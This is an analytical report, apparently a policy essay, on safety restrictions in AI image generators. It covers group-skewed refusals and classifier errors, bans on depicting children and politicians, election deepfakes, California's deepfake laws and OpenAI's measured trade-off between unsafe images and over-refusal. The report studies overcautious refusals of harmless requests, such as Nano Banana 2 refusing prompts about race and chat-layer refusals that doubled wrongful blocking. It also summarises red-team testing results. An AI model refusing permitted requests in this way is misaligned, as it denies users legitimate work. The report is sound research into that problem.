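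All five systems are now dated. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of stereotypes, also reports refusal rates for two newer ones. The researchers wrote 1,831 prompts that describe a scene without stating the attribute in a known stereotype, such as a sprinter's race, and submitted each prompt three times. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 returned no picture for 0.3% of the requests. Google's Nano Banana 2 returned none for 21.2%, including 44% of the requests based on stereotypes about race and 29.9% of those about religion. The published figures imply a combined rate below 10% for gender, age, disability and the other categories besides race, religion and profession.

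These rates are not typical either. The researchers had kept only prompts that led another model, Qwen-Image, to draw stereotypes, and some of the refused prompts barely describe a picture. One was "Brahmin people in a general social perception", and another asked for a bartender "being described" after taking an order. A chat model might reasonably answer such a prompt in words. But GPT Image 2 drew almost all of them, so odd wording can't be the whole explanation. Dai and colleagues note that the refused examples contained no slurs, sexual content or violence, and they think the prompts were refused because they combined a word for a group of people with a request to describe them. More than two years after Google suspended pictures of people in Gemini, one of the company's image models was still very restrictive about race.

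### What OpenAI's filter did to women in 2022

Filters can also change who appears in the pictures a generator does produce. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes an early case, in which OpenAI removed violent and sexual images from the model's training data. It set the filter to catch as much as possible, reasoning that a model can learn something later more easily than it can forget it. The filter removed about 5% of the collection, and most of those images did not break OpenAI's content policy.

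OpenAI compared captions before and after filtering and found that the word "woman" had become 14% less frequent and "man" 6% less. In an earlier experiment with a smaller model, the prompt "a ceo" produced mostly men before filtering and almost only men afterwards. OpenAI suggested that even an accurate filter would remove more pictures of women, because pictures on the internet show women in sexualised contexts more often. It also suggested that the filter itself might have been biased. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* later gave the same two explanations.

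OpenAI corrected the imbalance by giving some of the remaining images more weight in training. Suppose a collection has 1,000 pictures of women and 1,000 of men, and a filter leaves 860 and 940. If each remaining picture of a woman counts about 1.09 times as much as one of a man, the model learns as though the numbers were equal. OpenAI didn't sort the pictures by sex. It trained a classifier to estimate whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered collection, and gave each image the weight

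*w* = P(unfiltered | image) ÷ P(filtered | image).

An image with an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered collection would get a weight of 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or 4. Images similar to those the filter had removed therefore counted for more. After reweighting, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" were both within 1% of their original values.

The method can't restore a kind of picture that the filter removed completely. If the filter had removed every photo of breastfeeding, for example, there would be none left to weight. Still, OpenAI found the skew because it looked for it, and largely corrected it without letting the sexual images back in. The skew came from a rule about content, so replacing a ban on people with a content rule doesn't guarantee fair treatment of the people shown.

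### Later audits of filters

In *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (2024), Leu, Nakashima and Garcia ran harmless photos through three widely used NSFW classifiers, which are programs that flag images as "not safe for work". The table shows the share of harmless photos collected from the web that each classifier wrongly flagged.

| Classifier | Women | Men | Lighter skin | Darker skin | Children under 15 |
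|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-CNN, used to filter a research dataset | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| CLIP-classifier, supplied with the LAION-5B dataset | 18.5% | 0.7% | 8.4% | 1.9% | 1.2% |
| CLIP-distance, the safety checker in Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 5.5% | 4.1% | 5.2% | 1.6% | 9.1% |

The women in the flagged photos were mostly doing ordinary things such as eating, playing sports or posing for the camera. Leu and colleagues examined which parts of the photos had triggered the CLIP-classifier and found that it concentrated on women's faces. In one photo it focused on a woman's face although a man wearing much less stood beside her. Some of the few men it flagged had features that people associate with women.

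The effect of the 18.5% error rate on image generators depends on where a developer uses the CLIP-classifier. If a generator drew 1,000 harmless pictures of women and 1,000 of men, the classifier, used as a final check, would block about 185 of the pictures of women and 7 of the pictures of men. Women's share of the pictures would fall from 50% to about 45%. With the checker that Stable Diffusion 1.5 used, it would fall only to about 49.6%. LAION supplied the CLIP-classifier to help developers filter training data, and a developer who used it that way could produce a larger skew than the one OpenAI had to correct.

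All three classifiers wrongly flagged lighter-skinned people more often than darker-skinned people, which doesn't fit the expectation that filters always treat minorities worst. Leu and colleagues urge caution because they had about eight times as many pictures of lighter-skinned people. With more than 1,000 pictures of darker-skinned people, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the two groups of photos may have differed in other ways, such as the share that showed women. The children the classifiers flagged were often babies in nappies or without clothes. A provider worried about CSAM might accept those mistakes more readily than the flagging of women eating lunch.

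The audit measured only wrongly flagged images, so it can't show which classifier was best at finding explicit ones. The researchers consider such filters necessary.

A similar finding about art is weaker than it looks. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024) reports that of the 81 artworks that three classifiers all flagged as unsafe, 92.6% showed a female body and 13.6% a male one. But two of the classifiers wrongly flagged 8.3% and 7.7% of the works showing women, barely more than the 8.0% and 7.4% of all works they wrongly flagged. Most of the difference probably comes from how many of the works showed women, although both classifiers did flag women significantly more often than men.

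*Not Safe for All* (2026) found that safety filters can also discriminate against users who write in non-standard English dialects. The experiment used an image model from 2022 and dialect text written by a GPT model, which may not match how speakers of those dialects write.

There is much less evidence about disability and body type. According to *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), researchers have paid little attention to disability in image generators, and the studies it describes examine stereotypes in generated images rather than refusals. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) warns that NSFW classifiers may flag certain identities or bodies more than others, but it does not measure whether they do. In *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (2025), human raters more often judged generated images unsafe for work when the prompts described someone's looks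 negatively. If the raters were right, a filter that blocked more of those images would be working properly, and the fault would lie with the image model. The best evidence on religion is Nano Banana 2's refusal rate, which comes from only 67 prompts.

An uneven filter can also protect some people too little. *Adultification Bias in LLMs and Text-to-Image Models* (2025) compared how often Meta's image generator refused suggestive prompts about girls of different races. The generator refused fewer prompts about Black girls than about White or Asian girls, but the test was small and the differences were not statistically significant. If a larger test confirmed them, it would mean the filter protects Black girls less from abusive images, and loosening it would reduce that protection further.

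Publishing error rates for each group can help. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) notes that the 2018 *Gender Shades* audit found that some face-analysis software got the sex of darker-skinned women wrong more than 30% of the time. The companies named in the audit then updated their products and substantially narrowed the gap in error rates.

### Do bans on people harm representation?

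A total ban on depicting people removes everyone from the output, so critics who say it harms groups that already appear too rarely in pictures are making a poor objection. Nichol and colleagues trained an image model on data with all people removed. According to Creţu and colleagues, attempts to get it to draw a person of any kind failed. Such a model can't show too few women or too many white people, but it is useless to anyone who needs a picture of a person.

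Blanket restrictions hurt some users more than others. A designer who wants a picture of a smiling office worker can buy one of thousands of stock photos. *Advancing Innovation in Medical Presentations* points out that stock photos can be too expensive for medical teachers in developing countries and may show few people of some ethnicities and ages. A total ban treats all groups alike within the generator, but it sends users back to older photo collections in which some groups may be underrepresented.

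A partial ban has more direct effects. If a provider forbids pictures of children, its users can't illustrate a nursery, though they can still illustrate a law firm. Removing children from the training data can also change how a model draws adults. When Creţu and colleagues asked models filtered this way for a "woman", a "mother" and a "playground", the mothers looked older than those drawn by models trained on data that included children. When the training data consisted of pictures with faces, the filtered model was also worse at drawing playgrounds, and its women and mothers looked more like paintings than photos. The researchers also noticed more mothers with covered heads, though they didn't measure this.

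The filters caused part of the problem by mistakenly removing adults. Filters that made fewer such mistakes fixed some of the side effects but caused others in a second dataset. Some skew seems unavoidable, because photos of mothers often include their children, so filtering out children also removes mothers. The models were small, and the researchers expect that with more data the filtered models would have less trouble drawing playgrounds and mothers, though filtering would still change how those pictures look.

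Refusals about race could have a similar effect. When Dai and colleagues asked four models for a bride and groom at an outdoor ceremony, all four drew a white couple. A user who wants a different couple has to say so, and if the generator refused prompts that mention race, that user could only get the white couple. But Dai and colleagues didn't publish Nano Banana 2's refusal rate for prompts that ask for a person of a stated race in an ordinary scene. The refusals they describe mostly involved vague requests about whole peoples, so it isn't clear how often the model refuses these ordinary prompts.

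Restrictions are only one cause of skewed pictures, and probably not the largest. In *Demographic inaccuracies and biases in the depiction of patients*, Wiegand, Jung and colleagues (2025) generated 9,060 pictures of patients with 29 diseases. White people made up 87% of the patients in Adobe's pictures and 28% in Meta's, compared with 20% of real patients with these diseases. Between 3% and 5% of the generated patients looked overweight, compared with 32% of the general population, though weight is hard to judge from a face. The researchers mainly blame the training data. These gaps are much larger than the gap between women and men that Stable Diffusion's safety checker would create, so lifting every restriction would leave most of the skew.

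None of these studies measured whether the people left out were harmed. Leu and colleagues argue that users who see fewer women online may come to think women are less common in society, but they didn't test this. *Who's in and who's out* (2024) cites research showing that stereotyped images shape people's beliefs and behaviour. That makes the argument plausible, but seeing a stereotyped image is different from not seeing an image because a filter blocked it. Creţu and colleagues call for new ways to measure how filtering affects a model and the people who rely on it. A study could show some people a generator's filtered output and others its unfiltered output for several weeks, then compare what they believe about the groups depicted.

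### Which lost pictures can be replaced

Defenders of blanket restrictions can accept that all these drawbacks exist and still think them small, because someone who can't generate a picture can take, buy or draw one, while a teenager whose classmates have shared a fake nude can't undo it. This argument holds for many uses. A parent whose birthday edit is refused still has the original photo, and a teacher making a road safety poster can use a cartoon child if the ban covers only photorealistic images.

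The usual substitutes for generated images work less well in medicine. Teachers can't freely use photos of real patients, particularly when the face shows the symptoms. *Using AI Text-to-Image Generation to Create Novel Illustrations for Medical Education* gives this as a reason for trying generated faces to teach the signs of an underactive thyroid and of Horner syndrome, which affects the eye and face. *Exploring the Potential of DALL-E 2 in Pediatric Dermatology* tested 24 generated images of common childhood skin conditions, including eczema, impetigo and warts, and 18 of them were photorealistic. A ban on photorealistic images of children would block many pictures like these, even though they don't expose a real child's privacy.

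Wiegand and colleagues could not make pictures of people with HIV or liver cirrhosis in Adobe Firefly because the company's guidelines prohibited them. Both diseases carry a stigma, and the company might have been trying not to make it worse. But the rule also stops a clinic from using Firefly to make a leaflet showing an ordinary-looking person with HIV, which might reduce the stigma.

The blocked pictures wouldn't always have been good, though. In the same study, some generators drew women with prostate cancer and men with premenstrual syndrome. Such errors could mislead students, so the benefit of allowing medical images depends on an expert checking them.

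The restrictions also make it harder for researchers to study bias. *Adultification Bias* tested whether image models draw Black girls as older and in more revealing clothes than White girls, and found this bias in two of the four models it examined. The study had to leave out Google's Imagen, which refused too many prompts about minors. Those refusals kept Imagen from producing biased pictures of girls in that test, but they also prevented outsiders from checking how it would draw girls for customers whom Google allowed to depict children.

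Family photos are the hardest case because the argument for a ban is strongest when someone uploads a photo of a real child. Suppose a man wants to repair a torn 1958 photo of his mother at age six. She is now in her seventies and would welcome the repair, but the classifier detects a child, and a ban on editing children's photos blocks it. He can't buy a substitute, and a human restorer may cost more than he can afford. But the provider has no reliable way to confirm how old the photo is.

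In the inequality from the section on displacement, *s* is the share of blocked harmless images that users make elsewhere. It can also include images they replace with a stock photo or a drawing. If no abusers switch tools and users can replace none of the harmless images, a ban for Sora is worthwhile only when the ratio of harm to benefit is above 62,500. That threshold falls to 50,000 if users can replace 20% of the harmless images, and to 6,250 if they can replace 90%. Birthday cards are probably closer to 90%, and repairs of old family photos to 20%.

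A provider can avoid many of these mistaken refusals by applying its ban only to uploaded images. Under OpenAI's rules of March 2025, the school nurse could have got a picture of an invented girl with eczema, as long as the content filters classified it as medical. The man with the torn photo would still have been refused, because he needed to upload it.

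## Public figures, political deception and satire

A ban that covers only uploaded photos does little to keep politicians out of false pictures, because users can often generate a politician's face by typing a name. OpenAI blocked DALL·E from drawing any public figure, but dropped that rule in 2025. Whether the rule should be restored depends on how much deception it would prevent and how much legitimate speech it would block.

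### Who counts as a public figure?

A ban on depicting public figures requires deciding who counts as one. A president clearly does. Harder cases include a local councillor, who holds public office but is little known outside her town, and a man filmed shouting at a referee, who may be famous for a week without having wanted to be. American libel law has to classify such people too, but it makes suing harder for public figures, partly because they can reply in public, whereas a ban on depicting them gives them extra protection.

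An AI company that restricts images of political candidates also needs a list of their names. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026) found no central dataset of Americans who had run for office between 2023 and 2025. Its own list of 12,977 candidates, compiled from Ballotpedia, Wikipedia and other sources, left out council races and anyone who finished below second place. An AI company would have to compile such a list for every country it serves and update it after each election.

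Instead of keeping a list of public figures, a company could block images of anyone its model can draw from a name alone. This test would cover a president but not a town councillor whose face the model never learned. Someone could still upload the councillor's campaign photo and generate an image of her in handcuffs. Reporters would check a picture of a president's arrest within minutes, but a town without a newspaper may have nobody to check the councillor's. A ban on famous faces therefore mainly protects the people who can most easily correct a lie.

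Whoever keeps the list will also face pressure over who is on it. In NewsGuard's Epstein test, Gemini treated Donald Trump differently from other politicians. A government that could block a company's products would have leverage when asking for its own leader to be included.

### Deepfakes in the elections of 2024

In 2024, when many people expected AI fakes to mislead voters on a large scale, WIRED collected 78 cases of AI use in elections around the world. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed them all for the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* and judged that 39 were not meant to deceive anyone. Candidates or supporters used AI for campaigning in 22 of the cases, for example, and 19 of those seemed intended only to improve the campaign's material.

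For each of the other 39 cases, they estimated the cost of making something similar without AI, for instance by hiring a Photoshop expert or a voice actor. It never came to more than a few hundred dollars. Other fakes that year needed no AI. Someone cut the word "not" out of a video of the Indian opposition politician Rahul Gandhi, so that he seemed to predict his rival's victory. In the American election, the News Literacy Project found such "cheap fakes" seven times as often as AI-generated ones.

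This is a good argument that a ban would not stop a campaign or a foreign government. It is weaker for a bored user, who wouldn't pay $200 for a fake arrest photo but might type a sentence to get one. The catalogue can't show how many such users there were, because it contains only cases that journalists noticed. It also mixes pictures with sound and video. A rule about images would not have prevented one of the best-known American fakes of 2024, a robocall in Joe Biden's voice telling people not to vote in a primary. PolitiFact reports that it cost $1 and took its maker 20 minutes.

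Other accounts of that year are similar. According to VICE, the Alan Turing Institute identified only 27 pieces of AI-generated content that went viral during the European elections, which mostly reached people who already agreed with them. *Generative Propaganda* (2025), a study of Taiwan and India, also describes deceptive uses as rarer than researchers had expected, though it notes several exceptions that people considered influential.

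The study warns that looking only for deception can mean missing other political uses of AI. In Indonesia, the Golkar party used AI to show the dictator Suharto, who died in 2008, endorsing its candidates in a video described by NPR (2024). Few viewers can have thought he was alive. A ban on depicting public figures would have stopped the video if it covered the dead, but the need to prevent deception about who was speaking could hardly have justified stopping it.

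### Canada in 2025 and the American midterms of 2026

Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, collected 187,778 posts with images from X, Bluesky and Reddit in the week of the vote. Their detector flagged 5.9% of the images as deepfakes, a word they use for any AI-generated image, including those that show no real person. In a check on 1,220 images, the detector caught 77.9% of the AI-generated ones and wrongly flagged 0.8% of the real ones. If those rates held throughout, the true share would be

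(5.9% − 0.8%) ÷ (77.9% − 0.8%) ≈ 6.6%.

About half of the flagged images were harmless or had nothing to do with politics. On X, AI-generated images drew 0.5% of all views, and politically harmful ones only 0.1%. However, realistic fabrications that resembled news photos drew more views than most other kinds of political AI images. Livernoche and colleagues conclude that the danger comes from a few believable fakes rather than from a large number of them. That supports limiting realistic pictures of politicians more than banning all pictures of them.

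AI was much more prominent in the American midterms of November 2026 than in the 2024 campaigns, when the Wesleyan Media Project detected less than $50,000 of spending on AI-generated ads. The first two counts below come from the project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). The third is also the project's, as reported in Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026). The final total comes from Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026).

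| Date of count | AI ads identified | Spending on them |
|---|---|---|
| May | 33 | About $20 million |
| September 4 | 164 | Just under $80 million |
| October 11 | 220 | $137 million |
| After the election | Not given | $187 million |

These totals include ads that used AI only to replace stock footage, such as a shot of a handshake, so the amount spent on deepfakes of candidates was smaller. They also exclude ads whose use of AI nobody noticed.

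The Senate race in Texas produced some of the best-known examples. Rogelberg describes an ad by the Republican Ken Paxton in which an AI version of his opponent, James Talarico, wrote in a Bible with a crayon and gave a made-up speech about God and gender. According to Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), the speech was based on Talarico's real statements but changed some of his words and dropped some of the context. Egan and Stein (2026) reported that another group showed Talarico as Maria von Trapp, singing about changing children's gender to the tune of "My Favorite Things".

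Nobody would take the von Trapp ad for a recording of a real event. The crayon ad is harder to classify because the crayon is an obvious joke, but the altered words could pass for Talarico's own. A ban on depicting public figures would treat both ads alike. A rule against deception could allow the von Trapp ad while refusing the altered words in the crayon ad, but someone would have to check what Talarico had said.

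The sponsors of these ads had plenty of money and could have hired an actor or used an open-weight model if the leading generators had refused to depict Talarico. For campaigns, the share of blocked abusive images that users make elsewhere (*d* in the inequality from the section on displacement) is therefore probably close to 1. A ban would also have affected one party much more than the other, since Republican candidates and groups sponsored 81% of the ads counted by October. Any company that imposed a ban mid-race could have expected to be accused of bias.

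Ordinary users are the people a ban in a mainstream generator might stop, and the Brennan Center's tests show that these products still make false political images. OpenAI's own results look better. It tested its September 2026 models on prompts meant to break its political rules, 282 of them judging by its percentages. One violating image got past the checks on the main model, two on the smaller model and three on the previous version.

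Differences that small are not evidence of progress. The test also doesn't measure how easily someone can make a false picture of a politician. OpenAI put fabricated depictions of real people in a separate category, together with religious satire and attempts to evade its safeguards. In that category, 1.64% of prompts produced a violating image that the main model's checks missed.

### Did the fakes change anyone's mind?

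Views and spending show that people saw the fakes but don't show whether they believed them. After the midterms, Javaid (2026) pointed out in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that Talarico had been among the most deepfaked candidates. Talarico won, but that is weak evidence about the ads' effect because he might have won by more without them.

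A Utah Valley University study found that deepfakes could sway opinion as effectively as real media, and that people rated them at least as credible, according to KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media*. The effect may be weaker in elections. Someone in a study responds to the clip that a researcher provides, while a voter also sees rival ads and news reports, and often chose a party years ago.

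Gueorguieva and colleagues cite research suggesting that deepfakes are more likely to erode confidence in elections and the media than to change a candidate's popularity. Travis Ridout, who helps run the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that voters may be tempted to believe nothing. Politicians can exploit this distrust by claiming that real but embarrassing photos of them are fake, an advantage researchers call the liar's dividend.

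A ban in one product would do little to stop voters from doubting real pictures. They doubt them because they know people can make convincing fakes, and people could still do so with other tools if ChatGPT refused to draw politicians.

The best remaining argument for a ban is that averages, including the Canadian and American figures, don't rule out a rare disaster. A believable picture of a candidate collapsing, posted the night before a close election, might matter more than thousands of memes. But this argument supports blocking realistic pictures of false events, not blocking a drawing of a president in a history book.

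### What satirists, journalists and teachers would lose

The YouTube channel Diaper Diplomacy makes political parodies, often using AI to show public figures as children. The Texas Tribune (2026) described one that showed Trump as a baby and that YouTube had labelled as altered or synthetic. A ban on depicting public figures would stop a generator from making such parodies. A ban on photorealistic children might also stop it, although there is no real child to protect.

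Journalists also use these images. The Texas Tribune printed a frame from the baby video and added its own AI label. The Arizona Agenda, a local news organisation, made deepfakes to show its audience how easy it is to manipulate a video, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute analysis. Journalists in Venezuela used AI avatars to present news that could have brought government retribution on a human presenter. A ban on depicting public figures wouldn't affect avatars of invented people, but a ban on depicting anyone, like Google's in 2024, would.

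History teachers would usually lose less from a blanket restriction, because modern presidents are among the most photographed people in the world and a poster can use a real photo. But a teacher who wants pupils to compare a real picture with a convincing fake would need to find a fake that somebody else has already made.

Amateur satirists who can't draw and can't pay anyone who can have the fewest alternatives to image models, while professionals can draw cartoons as they always have. Losing cheap AI tools might also hurt political challengers more than officeholders, though the evidence is weak. Gueorguieva and colleagues found that the campaigns of sitting officeholders produced about 20% less detectable AI content than their challengers' campaigns did, but their measure includes text and doesn't track attacks on opponents. A ban based on fame could add to the imbalance, because it is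 more likely that an image model can reproduce the officeholder's face.

### How a judge struck down California's deepfake laws

California tried to restrict such images by law. On September 17, 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 2839, which barred people from distributing deceptive AI-generated media about candidates around elections, and AB 2655, which required large platforms to remove it. Christopher Kohls sued the same day. He had posted a parody video in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire", and Newsom had publicly denounced it. The satire site The Babylon Bee and the platforms X and Rumble also challenged the laws.

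John Mendez, a federal judge in Sacramento, blocked most of AB 2839 that October. He called it "a hammer instead of a scalpel" in his order, which Emmons quotes in *Judge blocks Gavin Newsom's AI censorship bill as violation of First Amendment*. He ruled against the whole law in August 2025. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a case page kept by Kohls's lawyers, sets out his reasoning.

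Mendez first noted that the law applied to fakes likely to harm a candidate's reputation or chances, but not to flattering ones. He found that it discriminated "based on content, viewpoint, and speaker", as quoted in Daily Journal's *Judge strikes down California deepfake law as unconstitutional* (2025). American courts apply their toughest test, strict scrutiny, to laws that discriminate in these ways. The government must show that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than it needs to.

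California said it was targeting only deliberate falsehoods that cause real harm. Mendez found that the law reached much further than the state's interest in honest elections could justify. It even let people who had not been injured sue. The state had gone straight to censorship when it could have relied on fact-checking and candidates' own responses.

California also argued that satirists could comply with the law by adding a label. Kohls's lawyers said the required label was too large to fit on his videos. Mendez held that forcing a comedian to add one would "kill the joke", and that this burden was enough to invalidate the requirement. He also found the law too vague, because California itself couldn't say whether Kohls's video broke it.

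AB 2655 would have made platforms take down reported deepfakes within 72 hours, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court sides with Musk, X on California law restricting election-related AI deepfakes*. It failed because Mendez held that it conflicted with Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from liability for most of what their users post. Security Boulevard's *Red Pilling of Politics* (2025) notes that he therefore did not have to decide whether AB 2655 also violated free speech. California appealed in September 2025, and the two sides were still filing briefs in March 2026.

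A trial judge's decision doesn't bind courts in other states. Kohls has also challenged a similar law in Minnesota, with a state legislator as his co-plaintiff. *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026) counted more than 30 states that had some law on AI-generated media in political advertising by June. The most common type requires a disclaimer. Some of these laws may survive a challenge even though AB 2839 did not, particularly if they require a smaller label.

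The First Amendment restrains only governments, so a satirist would have no constitutional claim against OpenAI if it restored DALL·E's ban. Mendez's reasoning can still help test whether a company's rule is sensible. A ban on depicting public figures is too broad, since it blocks far more than deception, but it is fairly clear, because a user who asks for a picture of the president can at least predict a refusal.

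### Labels and hidden marks

Labels would be the least restrictive remedy, but advertisers often leave them off. In the Wesleyan project's October count, more than 70% of the AI ads had no disclaimer. The real share is probably higher, because the project found some of its ads by searching for disclaimers.

Gueorguieva and colleagues looked at 505 posts on X with images that their software had flagged as AI-generated, and found no disclosure by the candidate or the platform on any of them. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because many of the flagged images could have been ordinary photos with nothing to disclose. When they tested the software on 340 images, half of them AI-generated, it wrongly flagged about 10% of the real ones (5.2% of the total). In the study itself, it flagged only 6.1% of the candidates' images, which is below that error rate.

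The study also found no overall link between whether a state had an AI election law and how much AI content its candidates produced. But most of these laws cover only deceptive material, while the study counted all AI content, so deception could have fallen without affecting the result.

Even when an ad has a label, viewers may miss it. Another ad showed an AI version of Talarico reading out his old tweets, with a disclosure in small, faint type in a corner. Hany Farid, an expert on digital fakes, told KEYT that he didn't notice the disclosure when he first watched the ad. He also thought that showing the candidate reading the tweets could reasonably count as deceptive even if the tweets were genuine, an objection that a bigger label wouldn't address.

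Hidden marks avoid some of the problems with visible ones, such as spoiling a joke. A screenshot doesn't preserve C2PA's record of origin, but the SynthID watermark is in the pixels, so it is more likely to survive copying. A journalist with the right software can use either to show that a picture is fake. Voters won't know about a mark, however, unless the platform reads it and tells them. A missing mark doesn't prove that a picture is real either, since someone may have made it with an open-weight model that adds none.

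### Limits on realism and rules for election season

A provider could instead refuse only photorealistic pictures of politicians. Cartoons would remain available, and the Canadian results suggest that this rule would cover the fakes most likely to attract attention. It would still block the von Trapp ad, which is photorealistic but deceives nobody. A narrower rule would refuse realistic pictures only when they show a politician in a false event that could plausibly be news, such as an arrest or a collapse. The software would then have to assess plausibility, which is difficult because real political events regularly seem absurd until shortly before they happen.

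Rules could also apply only near elections. Most American state laws on AI in campaigns start to apply between 30 and 120 days before a vote, and Texas bans political deepfakes for the last 30 days. Zelly Martin, who researches communication at the University of Tampa, told PolitiFact that much of the damage would have happened by then. The spending figures support this. If the counts in the table are comparable, sponsors had spent about 43% of the eventual $187 million by September 4, 60 days before the election, and 73% by October 11, 23 days before it.

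A short window makes more sense as protection against a last-minute fake, when there is no time for a correction to spread. It also makes clearer who is covered, because being on a ballot is much easier to establish than being famous, and the councillor is included if she is standing. The disadvantages are that a global company would have to follow every country's election calendar, and that satire is most valuable in the weeks before a vote. A company could reduce the effect on satire by refusing, during the window, only realistic pictures of candidates in false but believable events. It would refuse a picture of Talarico in handcuffs the night before the vote but still allow one of him in the Alps.

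## How broad and context-sensitive rules compare in measured results

A content rule that blocks a picture of Talarico in handcuffs but allows one of him in the Alps depends on software that can tell the two apart. OpenAI has tested how well its software follows its content rules and published the results in the system cards for its image models. The results include error rates for content rules but no comparison with a blanket restriction. The error rates make it possible to calculate how much the harm of an abusive image must exceed the benefit of a harmless one for a blanket restriction to be the better policy.

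### What extra caution cost in March 2025

When OpenAI launched image generation in GPT-4o, it tested two versions of the safety system. The first only checked prompts and finished images. In the second, the chat model could also decline a request before it reached the image tool. OpenAI measured how often each version produced images that broke its policy and how often it refused requests that the policy allowed.

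The prompts came from three sources. Outside red teamers tried to obtain forbidden pictures, and OpenAI turned thousands of their conversations into a test it could rerun automatically. OpenAI also generated thousands of synthetic conversations, some with uploaded images, to probe each part of its policy. The third source was a set of text prompts meant to reflect real use. Every column in the table gives failure rates.

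| Test prompts | Unsafe results, checks only | Unsafe results, with chat refusals | Over-refusal, checks only | Over-refusal, with chat refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red teamers | 4.5% | 2.9% | 5.9% | 14.4% |
| Synthetic conversations | 3.1% | 2.5% | 10.1% | 17.0% |
| Prompts reflecting real use | 7.1% | 6.8% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| Erotic content only, red teamers | 2.9% | 2.1% | 8.8% | 11.6% |
| Erotic content only, synthetic | 1.0% | 0.8% | 12.5% | 14.1% |

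On the red teamers' prompts, letting the chat model refuse cut unsafe results by about a third but more than doubled over-refusal. If a provider received equal numbers of forbidden and allowed requests, it would wrongly refuse about five more requests for each unsafe picture it avoided, and more than eleven on the synthetic conversations. The chat model may have made so many mistakes because it has to decide before the picture exists.

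On prompts reflecting real use, over-refusal rose only from 0.4% to 0.7%, or three more refusals per thousand allowed requests, which ordinary users would hardly have noticed. Most people want something like a logo or a birthday card, whereas red teamers look for the edge of a policy, so even their acceptable requests tend to resemble forbidden ones. The small increase supports the view that strict filters have little downside in practice, but the benefit was small too, since unsafe results fell by only 0.3 percentage points.

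The 0.7% figure also excludes two kinds of blocked images. The set it was measured on contained only text prompts, so it couldn't include cases where the age classifier mistook a woman's own photo for a child's. The figure also excludes everything the company blocked by design, such as harmless edits of children's photos.

Surprisingly, the realistic prompts led to unsafe results more often than the prompts written to defeat the safeguards. OpenAI didn't explain this, but it drew the realistic prompts from across its safety categories, so they were probably sensitive requests rather than a sample of everything people ask for. If 6.8% of all its images broke the rules, users would now be making about 272 million forbidden images a week, which is hard to believe.

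### How two checks caught 658 of 685 forbidden images

In April 2026, OpenAI tested Images 2.0 with prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures. An automated grader judged each resulting picture ten times, and OpenAI counted a picture as violating if the consensus was that it broke the policy. OpenAI then worked out which of the violating pictures its prompt check and its image check would have stopped. It did this for both standard mode and thinking mode.

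| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violating images | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by the image check | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Caught by the prompt check | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Caught by at least one check | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
| Missed, as a share of all images generated | 0.87% | 0.84% |

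In standard mode, the prompt check stopped 60 images that the image check missed. If the two checks had failed independently, both would have missed about 20 images (12.7% × 22.8% × 685). Both missed 27, so an image that got past one check was somewhat more likely to get past the other.

OpenAI had trained thinking mode to turn bad requests into acceptable pictures. As a result, it produced so few violating images that OpenAI ran the prompts again to collect enough for a reliable measurement, so that column has a larger total. Scaled down to 3,112 images, thinking mode would have produced about 208 violating images, of which the checks would have caught 182 and missed 26. That is 477 fewer violating images than standard mode produced, but the checks would have stopped almost all of those anyway, so the number reaching users fell by about one. The main benefit was to users who got a usable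 picture instead of a refusal.

OpenAI doesn't explain why the checks caught a smaller share in thinking mode. Most likely, the model softened the most blatant requests, which are the easiest for the checks to recognise. The prompt check's recall fell much further than the image check's, which fits this explanation because a prompt check is best at detecting blatant wording. The two modes let through nearly the same share of images overall, although someone who saw only the 12.5% might conclude that thinking mode let through three times as much.

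All of these rates depend on the grader. If the grader and the image check both classified a cruel picture as harmless, OpenAI would have counted it as safe, and the picture of the woman in the bar would have passed.

### One sexual image in 193

In September 2026, OpenAI published results for Images 2.5 and retested Images 2.0 alongside it. On prompts designed to break its rules, the main Images 2.5 model showed users an unsafe image 1.09% of the time overall and 0.52% for sexual content. Images 2.0 did so 1.64% of the time overall and 2.07% for sexual content.

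The percentages for sexual content are consistent with a test of only 193 sexual prompts, in which Images 2.5 failed once and Images 2.0 failed four times. With one failure in 193, a 95% confidence interval for the true failure rate runs from almost zero to nearly 3%. OpenAI notes that none of the differences in unsafe images shown to users was statistically significant.

The overall percentages are consistent with a total of 3,112 prompts, the same number as in April. If OpenAI reused its April prompts, Images 2.0 let through 27 violating images in April and about 51 in September. OpenAI may have changed the grader, the filters or the settings between the two tests. Results for two models are comparable only when they come from the same test.

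How the system avoided unsafe images also depended on the subject. It produced an acceptable image for 90.4% of political prompts and blocked 9.2%, but for sexual prompts it produced an acceptable image only 10.4% of the time and blocked 89.1%. Blocking was correct because OpenAI had written the prompts to obtain forbidden pictures. But the test doesn't measure how the same filters handle requests from a swimwear shop or a doctor who needs a picture of a breast examination.

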